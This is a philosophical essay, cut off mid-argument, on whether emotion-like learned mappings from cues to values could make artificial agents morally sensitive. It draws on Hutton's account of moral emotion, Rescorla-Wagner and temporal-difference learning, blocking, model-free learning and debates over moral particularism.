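# Learning to Detect Moral Value: Emotion as a Model for Artificial Agents

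## The question and the emotion-based model

The emotion-based model of moral sensitivity is the view that people detect cruelty, unfairness, need and similar features largely through emotions trained by experience. Over years of upbringing, people come to respond to a cry of pain or an unequal share with an emotion that marks the situation as bad. Aristotle, the Confucian philosopher Mengzi and the eighteenth-century moralist Francis Hutcheson held similar views. The model is relevant to artificial intelligence because machines can also learn to respond to features of their input. If emotional training makes people sensitive to moral value, comparable training might do the same for an artificial agent. But the agent might instead learn only the signs that usually accompany moral value, and fail when the signs and the value don't occur together.

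George Orwell describes such a response in *A Hanging* (1931). The narrator follows a condemned man for the last forty yards to the gallows of a prison in Burma. The prisoner steps aside to avoid a puddle, even though guards are holding him by both shoulders. The narrator writes that until he saw this, he had not understood what it means to kill a healthy man, or seen the "unspeakable wrongness" of doing so.

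Orwell may have invented part of this. The critic James Wood has observed that the puddle appears to come from Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (Interesting Literature, *A Summary and Analysis of George Orwell’s ‘A Hanging’*, 2021). The passage still works as an example, because other witnesses report much the same thing. In *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, the philosopher James Hutton (2024) cites a prison chaplain, quoted in the *New Statesman* in 1931, who said that nobody leaves an execution without "humiliation, horror and shame". Many of the people who felt this must have arrived believing that hanging was permissible.

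The sidestep gave the narrator hardly any new information, since he already knew that the prisoner was alive and well and that the rope would kill him. What could give anyone such a response? Three terms help in comparing the answers. A moral property is a feature such as being wrong, cruel, unfair or kind. A cue is a feature of a situation that a learner can detect and that comes to trigger an evaluation. An evaluation is a response that marks something as good or bad to some degree, whether or not anyone feels it. Here the sidestep was the cue, and the narrator's sudden sense of wrongness was the evaluation.

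### Three accounts of moral experience

One answer is that Orwell's words are literally true. A skilled forester can look at a tree and see a Scots pine, and defenders of "contentful" moral perception hold that a skilled moral agent can likewise see an act as cruel, with the cruelty as much a part of her visual experience as the colours. An effect in hearing suggests how this could happen. When researchers reduce a recorded sentence to a few whistling tones, people hear a jumble at first. After listening to the original recording, they hear words in the same tones. What they learned has changed what they hear, and moral beliefs or emotions might change what people see in a similar way.

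The evidence that they do so is thin. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, finds no experiment that shows perception with moral content. Preston Werner argues for such perception on the grounds that seeing an act as wrong is a different experience from seeing only its non-moral features. But that difference may lie in what the person feels rather than in what the person sees.

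In *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022), Jonna Vance and Werner made a less contested proposal. They argued that it is enough for perceptual attention to tend to go to the ordinary features that make an act wrong, such as a wince of pain, without anyone having to see the wrongness itself. Hutton grants that this explains why one passenger in a subway car notices a woman's discomfort while another does not. It also explains why the first passenger is less likely to misjudge whether she is suffering, since people report a target's features more accurately when an arrow has drawn their attention to it. Attention is also selective, so it can mark off part of a busy scene as one situation that calls for judgment.

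However, someone can notice a wince without registering that anyone has done wrong. Trivial cases aside, it is doubtful that any valid inference leads from purely non-moral premises to a moral conclusion, so some capacity beyond attention is needed. The senses also cannot detect much of what matters morally. A listener who recognizes the racial insult in a coded political remark, for example, draws on knowledge of history and changing usage.

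According to Hutton, emotion provides the further capacity. Anger at a remark presents the remark as an offence, and guilt presents one's own act as a culpable wrong. Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its object has the value that the emotion presents it as having. Emotions draw on memory, imagination and background knowledge as well as the senses, so they can respond to the coded remark. They also keep a person's attention on their object while he takes in more about it. Anger at an insult may fade, for example, when he notices the wry smile that shows it was a joke. Hutton suspects that the pattern Vance and Werner describe is an effect of emotion.

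### Experiences that overturn a belief

Hutton prefers emotion mainly because of cases where experience changed people's moral views. His favourite example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man held an ethics of progress that sometimes warranted executions. Then he watched a guillotining in Paris, heard a severed head drop into the box, and concluded that no theory of progress could justify it. Tolstoy already knew what guillotines do, and the sound of the head dropping would not have been a serious objection if a friend had mentioned it in an argument. Close attention to the scene should have led him to apply his theory to it, but he gave the theory up. Emotions can lead people to abandon a theory because they can conflict with what a person already believes, as when someone fears a spider she knows to be harmless.

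Hutton, in *Moral Experience* (2022), tests the idea on a case that the philosopher Richard Werner devised. Fred is a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm they do, and after careful study he has concluded that slavery would be justified in a few possible circumstances. While watching *Roots*, the 1977 television drama about American slavery, he decides that slavery is plainly wrong and abandons the theory that implied otherwise. Hutton then varies the case:

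- Barney shares Fred's views and follows the plot perfectly well, but he lacks emotional empathy. It is hard to see why he would change his mind. Research suggests that people with this deficit struggle to form moral judgments of their own where they have no rule to apply.
- Wilma reads the novel. She sees only words on a page, yet it is easy to believe that the book moves her and changes her view as the series changed Fred's.

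So the moral experience disappears when the emotion does, but it doesn't require seeing or hearing the events. A defender of moral perception can answer that the emotion comes first and then causes a perception of wrongness, which may be imagined. Hutton replies that this extra perception is unnecessary, because the emotion already presents slavery as bad and people often form evaluative beliefs by consulting their emotions. By 2024 he took the account combining emotion and perception more seriously, though only as a hypothesis, and he admitted that his earlier view was simpler. Some experiments suggest that emotions change how things look, but critics think the results may reflect shifts in attention. A learner would have to learn much the same thing on either account, since the emotion supplies the moral content in both.

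These are thought experiments, and the verdicts on them are partly guesses about what such people would do. A critic can also say that *Roots* taught Fred what slavery was like for the enslaved. Hutton agrees that it probably taught many viewers this, but Fred, as the case describes him, had already taken the suffering into account. Still, it seems doubtful that anyone knows suffering so thoroughly that a vivid portrayal adds no information. On Nicholas Sturgeon's reading, Fred unconsciously held an anti-utilitarian principle all along, and the drama brought out the contradiction. Hutton thinks this is uncharitable to everyone who has ever changed an ethical view. The cases make it likely that experience can lead to new moral beliefs through emotion, but they give weaker support to Hutton's stronger claim that every moral experience is an emotion.

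The case of a teacher whom Hutton calls Mr. Jaded challenges that stronger claim. After years in the classroom, he spots every instance of rudeness but reports no feeling about it, and he cannot state a rule for identifying it. He may have emotions too faint for him to notice. In the laboratory, people who see an emotionally charged image for about 25 milliseconds may show the bodily signs of an emotion but report no feeling, and these unnoticed reactions can still affect how much they think a drink is worth. Or perhaps he reasons by analogy from older cases that once made him angry. If so, a person can go on detecting a moral property after the feeling has gone, provided they first learned to detect it through that feeling.

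An emotion can misrepresent its object. Hutton imagines Katherine, who holds no principle against homosexuality but feels outrage when she sees two men kiss. Her outrage does not justify believing that the kiss is wrong, because nothing she saw makes it wrong. Julia's perception gives her no justification either, because it is influenced by her general belief that homosexuality is wrong, which she reached by a faulty inference. A perception influenced by a moral belief supports nothing unless that belief already has support from elsewhere, which leads to a regress. But a justified emotion requires only non-moral information and a disposition to respond to it fittingly. People acquire that disposition by habituation, in childhood and afterwards, without first having to justify any moral belief.

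Training therefore takes the place that first principles have in other theories, but it can also produce emotions like Katherine's. A trained emotion can do better than hers only if moral properties depend on non-moral ones in patterns that a disposition can match. Hutton thinks they plausibly do, though he calls his account a sketch. On this account, certain clusters of non-moral features predict wrongness with high accuracy, so someone who consistently disapproves of whatever has those clusters will track wrongness even if wrongness itself causes nothing. *Tracking* a property means varying reliably with it, including in cases unlike those met in training.

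### What moral sensitivity is

Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, asks how artificial systems might become sensitive to ethical concerns. As a first approximation, he defines such sensitivity as a "robust, reliable capacity to detect and respond appropriately to ethically relevant features" of a situation, act, agent or outcome. The capacity has to work in unfamiliar cases, and it has to include an appropriate response, so a system that detected distress but carried on as before would not qualify. Railton does not mention emotion in this definition, whereas Hutton's own formula has virtuous people responding to morally significant things with fitting emotions.

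Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity*, Formosa (2021) treats sensitivity as one trainable part of moral expertise, the part that picks up and organises the relevant information. Judgment, motivation and action are separate parts in this account. By this definition, the system that noticed distress and did nothing could still be sensitive.

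Moral knowledge also differs from sensitivity. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn sincerely believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he feels too guilty at the prospect to do it. His feelings respond to what matters even though his belief is false. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* argues that Huck deserves esteem only if he somehow appreciates the reasons for helping Jim as moral reasons, without believing that they are. A person can also have the knowledge without the sensitivity. Barney could learn from other people, or by reasoning, that burning a cat is wrong, but he might still fail to notice another cruelty that his rules didn't cover.

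Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, and people usually show it by giving reasons. Mr. Jaded is excellent at detecting rudeness but has little understanding of why it is wrong. Full moral agency requires more than any of these. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, lists features that various philosophers require for it and deny to AI systems, such as intentions, sentience and the ability to set one's own rules. A system without them might still be what Graff calls functionally moral, which means it does the right thing reliably enough in some range of situations. A good record does not establish this, because the system may have been lucky. The system must also be one that would act rightly in situations it has not yet faced.

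### The argument for machines

Hutton's papers concern human beings. Joined to Railton's definition, however, his account of emotion leads to an argument about machines.

1. Emotions give people some sensitivity to moral properties.
2. They do so largely because learning has tied cues to evaluations.
3. What matters for tracking is the response's function and reliability, not its biology or feel.
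4. A machine can acquire a mapping with that function and reliability.

Therefore a machine could be morally sensitive.

The conclusion is only about what is possible, not what existing systems can do. Premise 1 is also modest, since it allows for moods and phobias that distort emotions. Hutton suggests that competent judges learn when to distrust their emotions.

Premise 2 fits Hutton's emphasis on habituation, but it has somewhat more difficulty explaining the conversion cases. Tolstoy grew up among people who accepted executions, so his training is very unlikely to have taught him that executions are wrong. If learning explains his horror, he must have learned to feel it at mangled bodies and violent death in general, and then felt it at an execution even though his principles permitted executions. A machine would also need to generalise in this way, which is demanding.

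Railton supports premise 3 with a comparison to language. A translation system feels no nostalgia, but it may still translate "d'antan" in François Villon's line about the snows as "yesteryear" rather than the flat "previous years". Similarly, Railton argues, a system could model what other people feel and give their goals weight in its decisions without reliving their experience. Whether the premise holds depends on how one reads "respond appropriately". Someone who thinks the only appropriate response to cruelty is to be appalled by it will reject premise 3 regardless of any evidence about reliability.

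The mapping in premise 4 is a cue-to-value mapping, a learned function that takes cues as input and outputs an evaluation. The danger is that the machine learns a proxy, a feature that usually but not always accompanies a moral property. Crying usually accompanies harm, for example, but babies cry at vaccinations, and a pensioner who has lost her savings to a swindler may not cry.

Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build artificial systems able to make moral decisions, have taken two approaches. In the top-down approach, programmers write moral principles into the system. Graff gives the general form of such a rule as F₁, …, Fₙ → A, meaning that the system does A when features of types F₁ to Fₙ are present. For example, a rule might tell a care robot to alert the family if a patient refuses a medicine and going without it raises the risk of a lethal disease. Whether the robot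 should do so depends on how clearly the patient is thinking and how overbearing the family is, and families can be overbearing in more ways than a finite list of types can cover. Adding that the family must show appropriate concern does not help much, because the robot then needs rules for recognising appropriate concern.

In a bottom-up design, the system learns from cases, and nobody has to write down in advance which features count. Graff describes a 2006 study in which Guarini trained an artificial neural network on 60 college students' moral intuitions about examples, and the network generalized to new examples with some accuracy. The emotion-based model treats human beings as mostly bottom-up learners too. Railton also argues that if engineers add principles to a finished intelligence, someone can probably remove them without harming the rest of it, while a sensitivity that grew out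 of the system's general ability to learn about the world would be harder to remove without damage.

Graff doubts that learning from cases will produce full moral sensitivity either. Any finite set of examples can be extended to new cases in indefinitely many ways. Children extend the examples roughly as their teachers do because they share a biology and a culture with them. Children follow a pointing finger, hear reproach in a tone of voice, and can imagine being the person they have hurt. A network typically receives a label, such as "wrong" or "wrong to degree x", and may learn to respond to something that merely happened to go with the label. This is more an objection to a training method than to the possibility that premise 4 asserts, since engineers could give a machine richer feedback than labels. How much richer the feedback would have to be depends on how learning attaches a value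 to a cue.

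## How a cue comes to carry an evaluation

Research on how cues acquire value goes back to Ivan Pavlov, who showed around 1900 that an animal will respond to a neutral stimulus once food has followed it often enough. Most later theories divide this kind of learning into four steps. The learner registers a cue and predicts, from past experience, how good or bad the outcome will be. It then receives feedback, which researchers call the teaching signal. The difference between the feedback and the prediction, called the prediction error, changes the cue's value for next time.

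Part of a moral upbringing may work this way. Suppose a toddler pulls another child's hair. She expects nothing bad, but the other child screams and her father scolds her. The outcome is much worse than she predicted, so the next time she reaches for someone's hair, the act seems slightly bad to her before anyone has reacted.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Psychologists once assumed that a cue gains value simply by occurring close in time to something good or bad. Experiments in the late 1960s ruled this out, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, and prediction error became the leading explanation of learning. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner stated the idea as an equation. In simplified form, it is:

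change in V = learning rate × (feedback − summed prediction)

V is the value of a single cue, and the summed prediction is the total value of all cues present. The original equation, which *How common is a common error term?* gives in full, multiplies two learning rates, one for the cue and one for the outcome.

In the toddler's case, let V measure how bad hair-pulling seems to her. With a learning rate of 0.2 and feedback of 1 each time, the first three occasions go as follows:

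| Occasion | Prediction | Error | Change in V | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |

Each change is smaller than the last because the outcome is less of a surprise. After n occasions the value is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.89 after ten. The same rule lowers the value when the bad result stops occurring, a decline psychologists call extinction. If hair-pulling has no bad result on the fourth occasion, the feedback is 0, the error is −0.488, and the value falls to about 0.39.

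A cue can also acquire a negative value, which cancels the value of other cues. Suppose insults usually hurt people but never when the speaker smiles wryly. The value of the insult then approaches 1 and the value of the smile approaches −1, so together they predict no harm. Hutton's example of anger that fades at a wry smile could depend on this kind of learning.

Because the rule adds up predictions, an act can come to seem less bad even when a scolding still follows it. If a child has learned separately that shouting and hitting each lead to a scolding of size 1, she expects a scolding of size 2 when she does both at once. A scolding of size 1 then gives an error of −1, and the scolding she predicts for each act falls from 1 to 0.8. Rescorla observed this effect in animals, and *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* uses it to illustrate that only unexpected feedback drives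 learning.

### Blocking

Leon Kamin's experiments led to the rule. He trained rats until one cue, such as a light, fully predicted an outcome. Then he added a second cue, such as a tone, and the same outcome followed the pair. The rats learned little about the tone, even after many pairings. Kamin's explanation, as Siegel and Allan (1996) describe it in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, was that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them. The rats already expected the outcome when they saw the light, so the light *blocked* learning about the tone. Psychologists had usually explained such failures by saying that the animal wasn't attending to the second cue.

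The same thing could happen in moral learning. Suppose a child has learned that onlookers' disapproval fully predicts punishment, so disapproval has a value of 1. She then sees a series of incidents in which someone is harmed, onlookers disapprove, and punishment follows. The summed prediction and the feedback are both 1, so the error is 0 and the cue "someone is harmed" gains 0.2 × 0 = 0, however many incidents she sees. When she later comes across harm that nobody disapproves of, the rule gives it no negative evaluation.

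Every harmful act in this example led to punishment, so the rule can select the less relevant cue even when nothing is wrong with the feedback. The child's learning is still a sensible way to predict punishment. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* describes blocking in people who learn which foods cause an allergic reaction. If apples already account for a patient's reaction, the fact that he also ate another food is weak evidence against that food. Disapproval does predict punishment in the child's world, but the rule only predicts punishment, which is a different task from detecting harm.

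Two cues also compete when the learner meets them together from the start. If disapproval and harm are equally noticeable, each ends up with a value of 0.5. If the learning rate for disapproval is three times as high, perhaps because angry faces are so conspicuous, disapproval ends up with 0.75 and harm with 0.25. Lanzetta and Orr ran a fairly similar experiment, which Siegel and Allan summarise. Participants saw a photograph of a face and heard a tone before an electric shock. When the face was fearful, they learned little about the tone. A tone is an arbitrary signal, so it's hard to say how well harm would compete with a face.

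Blocking ends when the learner sees cases that separate the two cues. If someone is harmed with no onlookers present and punishment still follows, the summed prediction is 0, the error is 1, and harm's value rises from 0 to 0.2. If onlookers disapprove of something harmless and no punishment follows, disapproval loses value. With enough cases of both kinds, harm approaches 1 and disapproval approaches 0. What a learner detects therefore depends on whether its training includes such cases, regardless of the total number of examples.

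Researchers disagree about how robust blocking is. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that their methods, such as relying on a single control procedure, may explain the failures. Other evidence suggests that blocking is incomplete. According to *The fate of redundant cues*, animals respond more strongly to a blocked cue than to a cue that the outcome followed only half the time. This is hard to explain if the blocked cue has no value, as Rescorla and Wagner's equation implies. In the example above, a real child would probably still learn something about harm, though less than she should.

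### Earlier cues and new cases

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each experience as a single trial and takes no account of time. But people often need to recognise that something bad is about to happen. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to sequences of events, in a method called temporal-difference learning. Its error term is:

error = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the feedback that arrives at that moment, and V(state) is the value of the current situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of what comes later. The learner no longer has to wait for the final outcome, because it can use the next prediction to correct the one before it.

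Suppose that a raised fist leads to a blow and the blow leads to feedback of 1, with a learning rate of 0.2 again and a γ of 0.9. On the first occasion the blow's value rises to 0.2, but the fist's stays at 0 because the blow had no value yet when the fist's value was updated. On the second occasion the blow already has a value of 0.2, so the error for the fist is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18, and the fist's value rises to 0.036. On the third it reaches about 0.094. In the long run the blow's value approaches 1 and the fist's approaches 0.9, and whatever regularly comes before a raised fist also begins to gain value.

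In this way, a learner can become uneasy at a threat before anyone is hurt. A learned cue can also serve as feedback, so a disapproving look can teach a child even if no punishment follows. But misplaced values spread in the same way. If a learner has given disapproval the negative value that belongs to harm, anything that regularly precedes disapproval will seem bad, including a harmless breach of etiquette.

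The brain appears to do something similar. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques behaved much like this error term. The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, did not change their firing at a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. When Steinberg and colleagues later used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, the rats learned about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked. But Dudhabhate and Costa also describe findings that the theory does not easily explain. For instance, dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, and dopamine contributes to learning even where there is no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or abandon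 it.

A recent result raises doubts about whether learning happens trial by trial. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone signals sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed about 94 pairings to learn this, while those that waited ten minutes needed about 9, so both groups took roughly the same total time. Learning about electric shocks followed a similar pattern. The equations above let the modeller choose the learning rate, but in these mice it depended on the time between outcomes. If children learn in the same way, ten scoldings in an afternoon may teach them little more than one would.

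So far the learner has attached values to cues it has met before. A moral learner also has to evaluate new situations, and a neural network is one way to do this. Siegel and Allan point out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, a method for training simple networks. Such a network represents a situation as a set of features and evaluates it by adding up their weights. Suppose that, from scenes involving people, it has learned weights of 0.5 for screaming, 0.3 for flinching and 0.2 for blood. Given a dog that flinches and bleeds, it will output 0.5, even though no dog appeared in its training. Tolstoy's horror at the guillotine would require the same kind of generalization.

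In a network with a single layer of weights, each feature always shifts the evaluation in the same direction. This is too crude for many moral cases, since a smile makes a gift nicer but an attacker's smile makes an injury more sinister. Networks with hidden layers between input and output can handle such cases because training can produce internal units that respond to combinations, such as smiling while hurting someone. Reward models, which score an AI system's outputs during training, have many such layers. A deeper network still evaluates new cases by their similarity to those it was trained on, and that similarity depends on the features it has learned.

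Competition between cues can also distort the weights. In a 1988 study by Gluck and Bower, people learned to diagnose fictitious patients who had either a common disease or a rare one. Patients with one particular symptom were equally likely to have either disease, but people who saw that symptom diagnosed the rare disease more often. A simple network using the delta rule did the same, probably because other symptoms already accounted for the common disease, so this symptom gained more weight for the rare one.

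### Model-free and model-based learning

The rules described so far attach a value directly to a cue, a situation or an action, without recording why it is good or bad. Researchers call this *model-free* learning. A *model-based* learner stores information about what causes what, and works out the value of an action from its expected consequences. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) illustrates the difference with a rat in a maze. A model-based rat learns a map that includes the location of the cheese. A model-free rat feels an urge to turn right in the red room, because turning right there once led to cheese, and an urge to turn left in the blue room, because that leads to the red one. By following these urges, it can reach the cheese without knowing where it is going.

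The clearest evidence that animals learn in the model-free way comes from devaluation experiments. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then take it out of the apparatus and feed it until it loses interest in food. When they put it back, in some conditions the rat presses the lever again, although it no longer wants the food. A model-free account explains this easily, since the rat assigns value to the pressing itself. A model-based rat would expect food, place little value on it, and leave the lever alone.

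Devaluation has a human parallel in a nurse who learns to keep quiet in the operating theatre because a surgeon snaps at anyone who speaks. Years later she no longer cares what he thinks, but she still feels dread whenever she is about to point out a mistake. A model-free response like hers can change only through new experience, and well-practised responses change slowly. When experimenters lace a familiar food with a substance that makes rats ill a few hours later, heavily trained rats may need several bouts of nausea before they give up the food, while rats with little training adjust faster.

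Model-based learning is more flexible, but it needs more memory and computation, and each extra step can introduce an error. In a stable environment, the simpler method may do better. Greene uses the contrast to ask when people should trust their moral intuitions. He adds that the two types of learning don't correspond neatly to intuition and reasoning. Rats and people navigate with mental maps without deliberate thought, and some moral intuitions may likewise come from unconscious models. Greene expects these intuitions to be fairly rigid too, because people can't directly inspect or revise an unconscious model.

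Much of what Hutton wants emotion to do seems to require a model as well as stored values. For example, to be angry at a coded racial insult, a listener has to work out what the speaker means by it. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a moral robot should remember pairs of actions and outcomes in addition to values. Unlike a robot that stores only a value for each action, it could then look up what an action is likely to cause, or search for an action that produces a desired outcome.

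### Learning from pairings and from other people

In research on evaluative conditioning, psychologists study how people come to like and dislike things. A typical experiment pairs an unfamiliar soda brand with pleasant pictures, and participants may then like the brand better, as Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) explain in *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*. The procedure resembles Pavlov's, applied to attitudes, but *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning* questions whether the change follows automatically from pairing. Distraction disrupts the effect, which is stronger in people who can remember which items went together and, in some studies, appears only in them. On one account, people form a belief such as "this brand goes with that picture", and their liking depends on the belief.

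How people interpret a pairing can also affect their evaluation of the cue. In an experiment described in *The role of evaluatively conditioned stimuli in iconic memory*, Fan and colleagues paired invented vaccine brands with negative or neutral items. Participants preferred the brands paired with negative items, but the preference reversed when they had to perform a second task at the same time. Perhaps those who could concentrate assumed that the vaccine prevents the bad thing, while those who were distracted relied on simple association. Moral learners face the same difficulty because rescuers and attackers both appear in scenes of suffering. A learner that registers only which things occur together could therefore come to evaluate rescuers, such as firefighters, negatively.

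People and animals also learn values by watching how others react. Jesse Prinz reports in *Gut Reactions* (2004) that a monkey comes to fear snakes only if, during a critical period, it sees another monkey react to one with aversion. Seeing another monkey grimace at a handgun does not make it fear handguns. Evolution has apparently made some cues much easier to learn about than others. Human children may have a similar head start with screams and angry faces. The designers of a machine would have to supply that head start in some other way.

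Balkenius and colleagues describe how a robot might learn by watching one person hit another. The robot detects the victim's cry or pained expression and lowers the value it assigns to hitting, as it would if it had hit someone itself and received bad feedback. They also suggest that the robot's emotions could depend on its predictions. It would be relieved when an expected bad event didn't happen and frustrated when an expected good event didn't happen. Shame would be the expectation of social punishment.

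This kind of feedback contains more information than the bare labels Graff criticised, and it is closer to the harm than onlookers' disapproval is. But from a single observed blow, the robot might conclude that hitting is bad, that this attacker is hostile, or that the victim is someone who gets hit. Balkenius and colleagues accept that each of these can be reasonable to learn. People can also copy the act. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children aged about three and a half to six watched an adult attack a doll. They were later more aggressive towards it than children who had not watched an attack. Because a doll doesn't cry, these children had no victim's reaction to learn from.

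### Calibration files

Prinz calls the set of cues that a person ends up with a *calibration file*. He describes it as a structure in long-term memory containing many representations, each of which can trigger the same or a similar bodily response. On his account, the emotion is the person's perception of that response. A file for jealousy might include the explicit judgment that a lover has been unfaithful, the observation that he keeps working late, and the smell of an unfamiliar perfume on his clothes. Different items set off the emotion on different occasions, and none is needed every time.

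Some files develop from an innate predisposition. Fear, for example, may come ready to respond to loud noises, sudden loss of support, darkness and snakes. Others come from experience and put an existing response to a new use. Prinz compares this to a spy who coughs to signal that the microfilm has arrived. Coughing evolved to clear the throat and can still do so, but it now also carries a message. Similarly, anger can become jealousy, while remaining anger, once thoughts about infidelity control it. A single episode, such as a woman's fury at losing her job, doesn't create a new emotion, because a link in memory has to make the response reliable.

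A calibration file stores part of a cue-to-value mapping. Its cues can include judgments as well as sights and smells, so what people read or conclude can also trigger an emotion. Prinz says less about how strongly each item triggers the response, or how that strength changes. The Rescorla-Wagner rule could describe both, but it also implies blocking, so a person whose file already contains a perfectly reliable sign of infidelity would be slow to add another.

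Erick Ramirez (2013), in *Critical review*, questions Prinz's claim that the file is a cause of the emotion but not part of it. Prinz admits that there are fewer distinct bodily states than emotions, so anger and indignation may involve the same one. In that case, Ramirez argues, only the files distinguish the two emotions, and it's hard to see how anyone could be angry without using the file for anger. He prefers a prototype theory, on which a feeling with some degree of pleasantness and arousal counts as anger if the whole episode resembles a learned script for anger more than any other script. The two views differ on what an emotion consists of, but both require the person to have learned which situations call for which response.

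Files can be retrained, which offers some hope for people like Hutton's Katherine, who is outraged when she sees two men kiss. New evidence alone may not be enough. Prinz observes that a negative feeling may linger after someone discovers that her jealousy was groundless, much as the sated rat goes on pressing the lever. By the Rescorla-Wagner rule, Katherine's outrage should fade if she repeatedly sees such couples and nothing bad follows. In the equation, this fading is simply a loss of value, but in animals an extinguished response often partly returns after a break, so the old link probably survives in some form.

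## Whether moral properties form a pattern that can be learned

A learner can extend an evaluation from old cases to new ones only if the cases share something it can detect. It isn't obvious that cases of cruelty do. A man beats a dog. A mother stops speaking to her son for a week because he lost a tennis match. Some schoolchildren invite an unpopular classmate to a party that doesn't exist. These acts look and sound nothing alike, and the last could pass for a friendly gesture. Kindness varies just as much. It can mean bringing soup to a sick neighbour or telling a friend that his novel isn't ready to publish.

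Hutton's account of emotion depends on moral properties forming a pattern, because he holds that clusters of non-moral features predict wrongness with high accuracy. If cruel acts had no non-moral features in common, a learner could study thousands of them and still have no basis for evaluating the next one.

### Shapelessness

Most philosophers accept that moral properties *supervene* on non-moral ones, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In 1981, John McDowell pointed out that this does not guarantee that the acts a moral term covers will form a recognisable group to someone who lacks the term. There may be, he writes in a passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, "no way, expressible at the level supervened upon" of grouping just those items together. Philosophers call such a term *shapeless* with respect to the non-moral.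 McNaughton and Rawling's *Naturalism and Normativity* offers tin openers as a comparison. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no concept of purpose, so a physicist using only physical concepts would see no sense in grouping all of them together.

The cruel acts described above look different, but in each of them someone knowingly makes another person or an animal suffer. Dentists knowingly cause pain too, so cruelty must involve something more. Perhaps the suffering has to be needless, or too great for what it achieves. But applying that test to a coach who reduces a swimmer to tears before a final already requires a moral judgment about which aims justify which pains. If McDowell is right, someone with no grasp of cruelty may be unable to complete the definition.

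This does not yet show that there is no pattern. McDowell presented his point as the removal of a prejudice, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. Väyrynen also distinguishes two easily confused claims. The weaker is that no non-moral description is part of the *meaning* of a word such as "cruel". This could be true even if all cruel acts share a non-moral feature that someone might discover, just as people used the word "water" before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen. The stronger claim, the only one that would be a problem for a learner, is that cruel acts have no unifying non-moral similarity at all.

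Väyrynen adds that shapelessness, if it exists, is probably not peculiar to morality. The things we call "pain" or "belief" may share no similarity that can be described without psychological terms, yet people learn to use both words. A group that is shapeless in one vocabulary may have a clear shape in a richer one, so whether it can be learned depends heavily on what the learner can represent. A machine that could work out what people want and fear would have a better chance of learning what cruelty is than one that could represent only physical shapes and sounds.

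### Features that count both ways

Another challenge comes from Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism. Particularists deny that morality depends on principles, while generalists hold that it does. Dancy's main argument is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, a view known as holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is usually a reason to make the remark, and a stronger one if the mood is too sombre. But if the remark humiliates someone, the humour may make it worse, because people will laugh.

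Dancy thinks that even kindness and justice can vary in this way. Rebecca Stangl (also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) disagrees in part, arguing that vices always count against an act but virtues can count either way, as when an act of mercy is wrong because it is unjust. On her view, a machine could safely give cruelty a negative value in every case, but could not always give mercy a positive one. Shapelessness and holism are different claims, but Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks a concept like cruelty cannot be divided into a description and an evaluation is committed to both.

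Holism rules out a network with a single layer of weights, but not one with hidden units. Let F be 1 if a remark is funny and H be 1 if it humiliates someone, with each 0 otherwise. Suppose that humour contributes 1 to the value of a harmless remark and −1 to the value of a humiliating one. A single weight for F cannot be both 1 and −1. But the formula F − 2FH gives the right contribution, and a network with one hidden unit that responds to "funny and humiliating" can learn it.

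So a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and still follow a regular pattern. Generalists make the same point against Dancy. For example, on one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness is consistent with the moral law. This principle allows the moral relevance of happiness to vary. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". A learner could exploit an accidental regularity too, but would have little reason to expect it to hold in unfamiliar cases.

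### The argument from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They were willing to accept that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another, but not that moral terms lack a pattern. They begin with someone who learns that an act involves breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. When she later discovers that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. Each time, she changes her verdict after learning more about the non-moral facts.

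The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out the argument that they build on this dependence. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. There is no moral difference without a non-moral difference, so the non-moral facts settle which acts are right.
2. In principle, then, one could list every non-moral way for an act to be right: N₁ or N₂ or N₃, and so on, perhaps without end.
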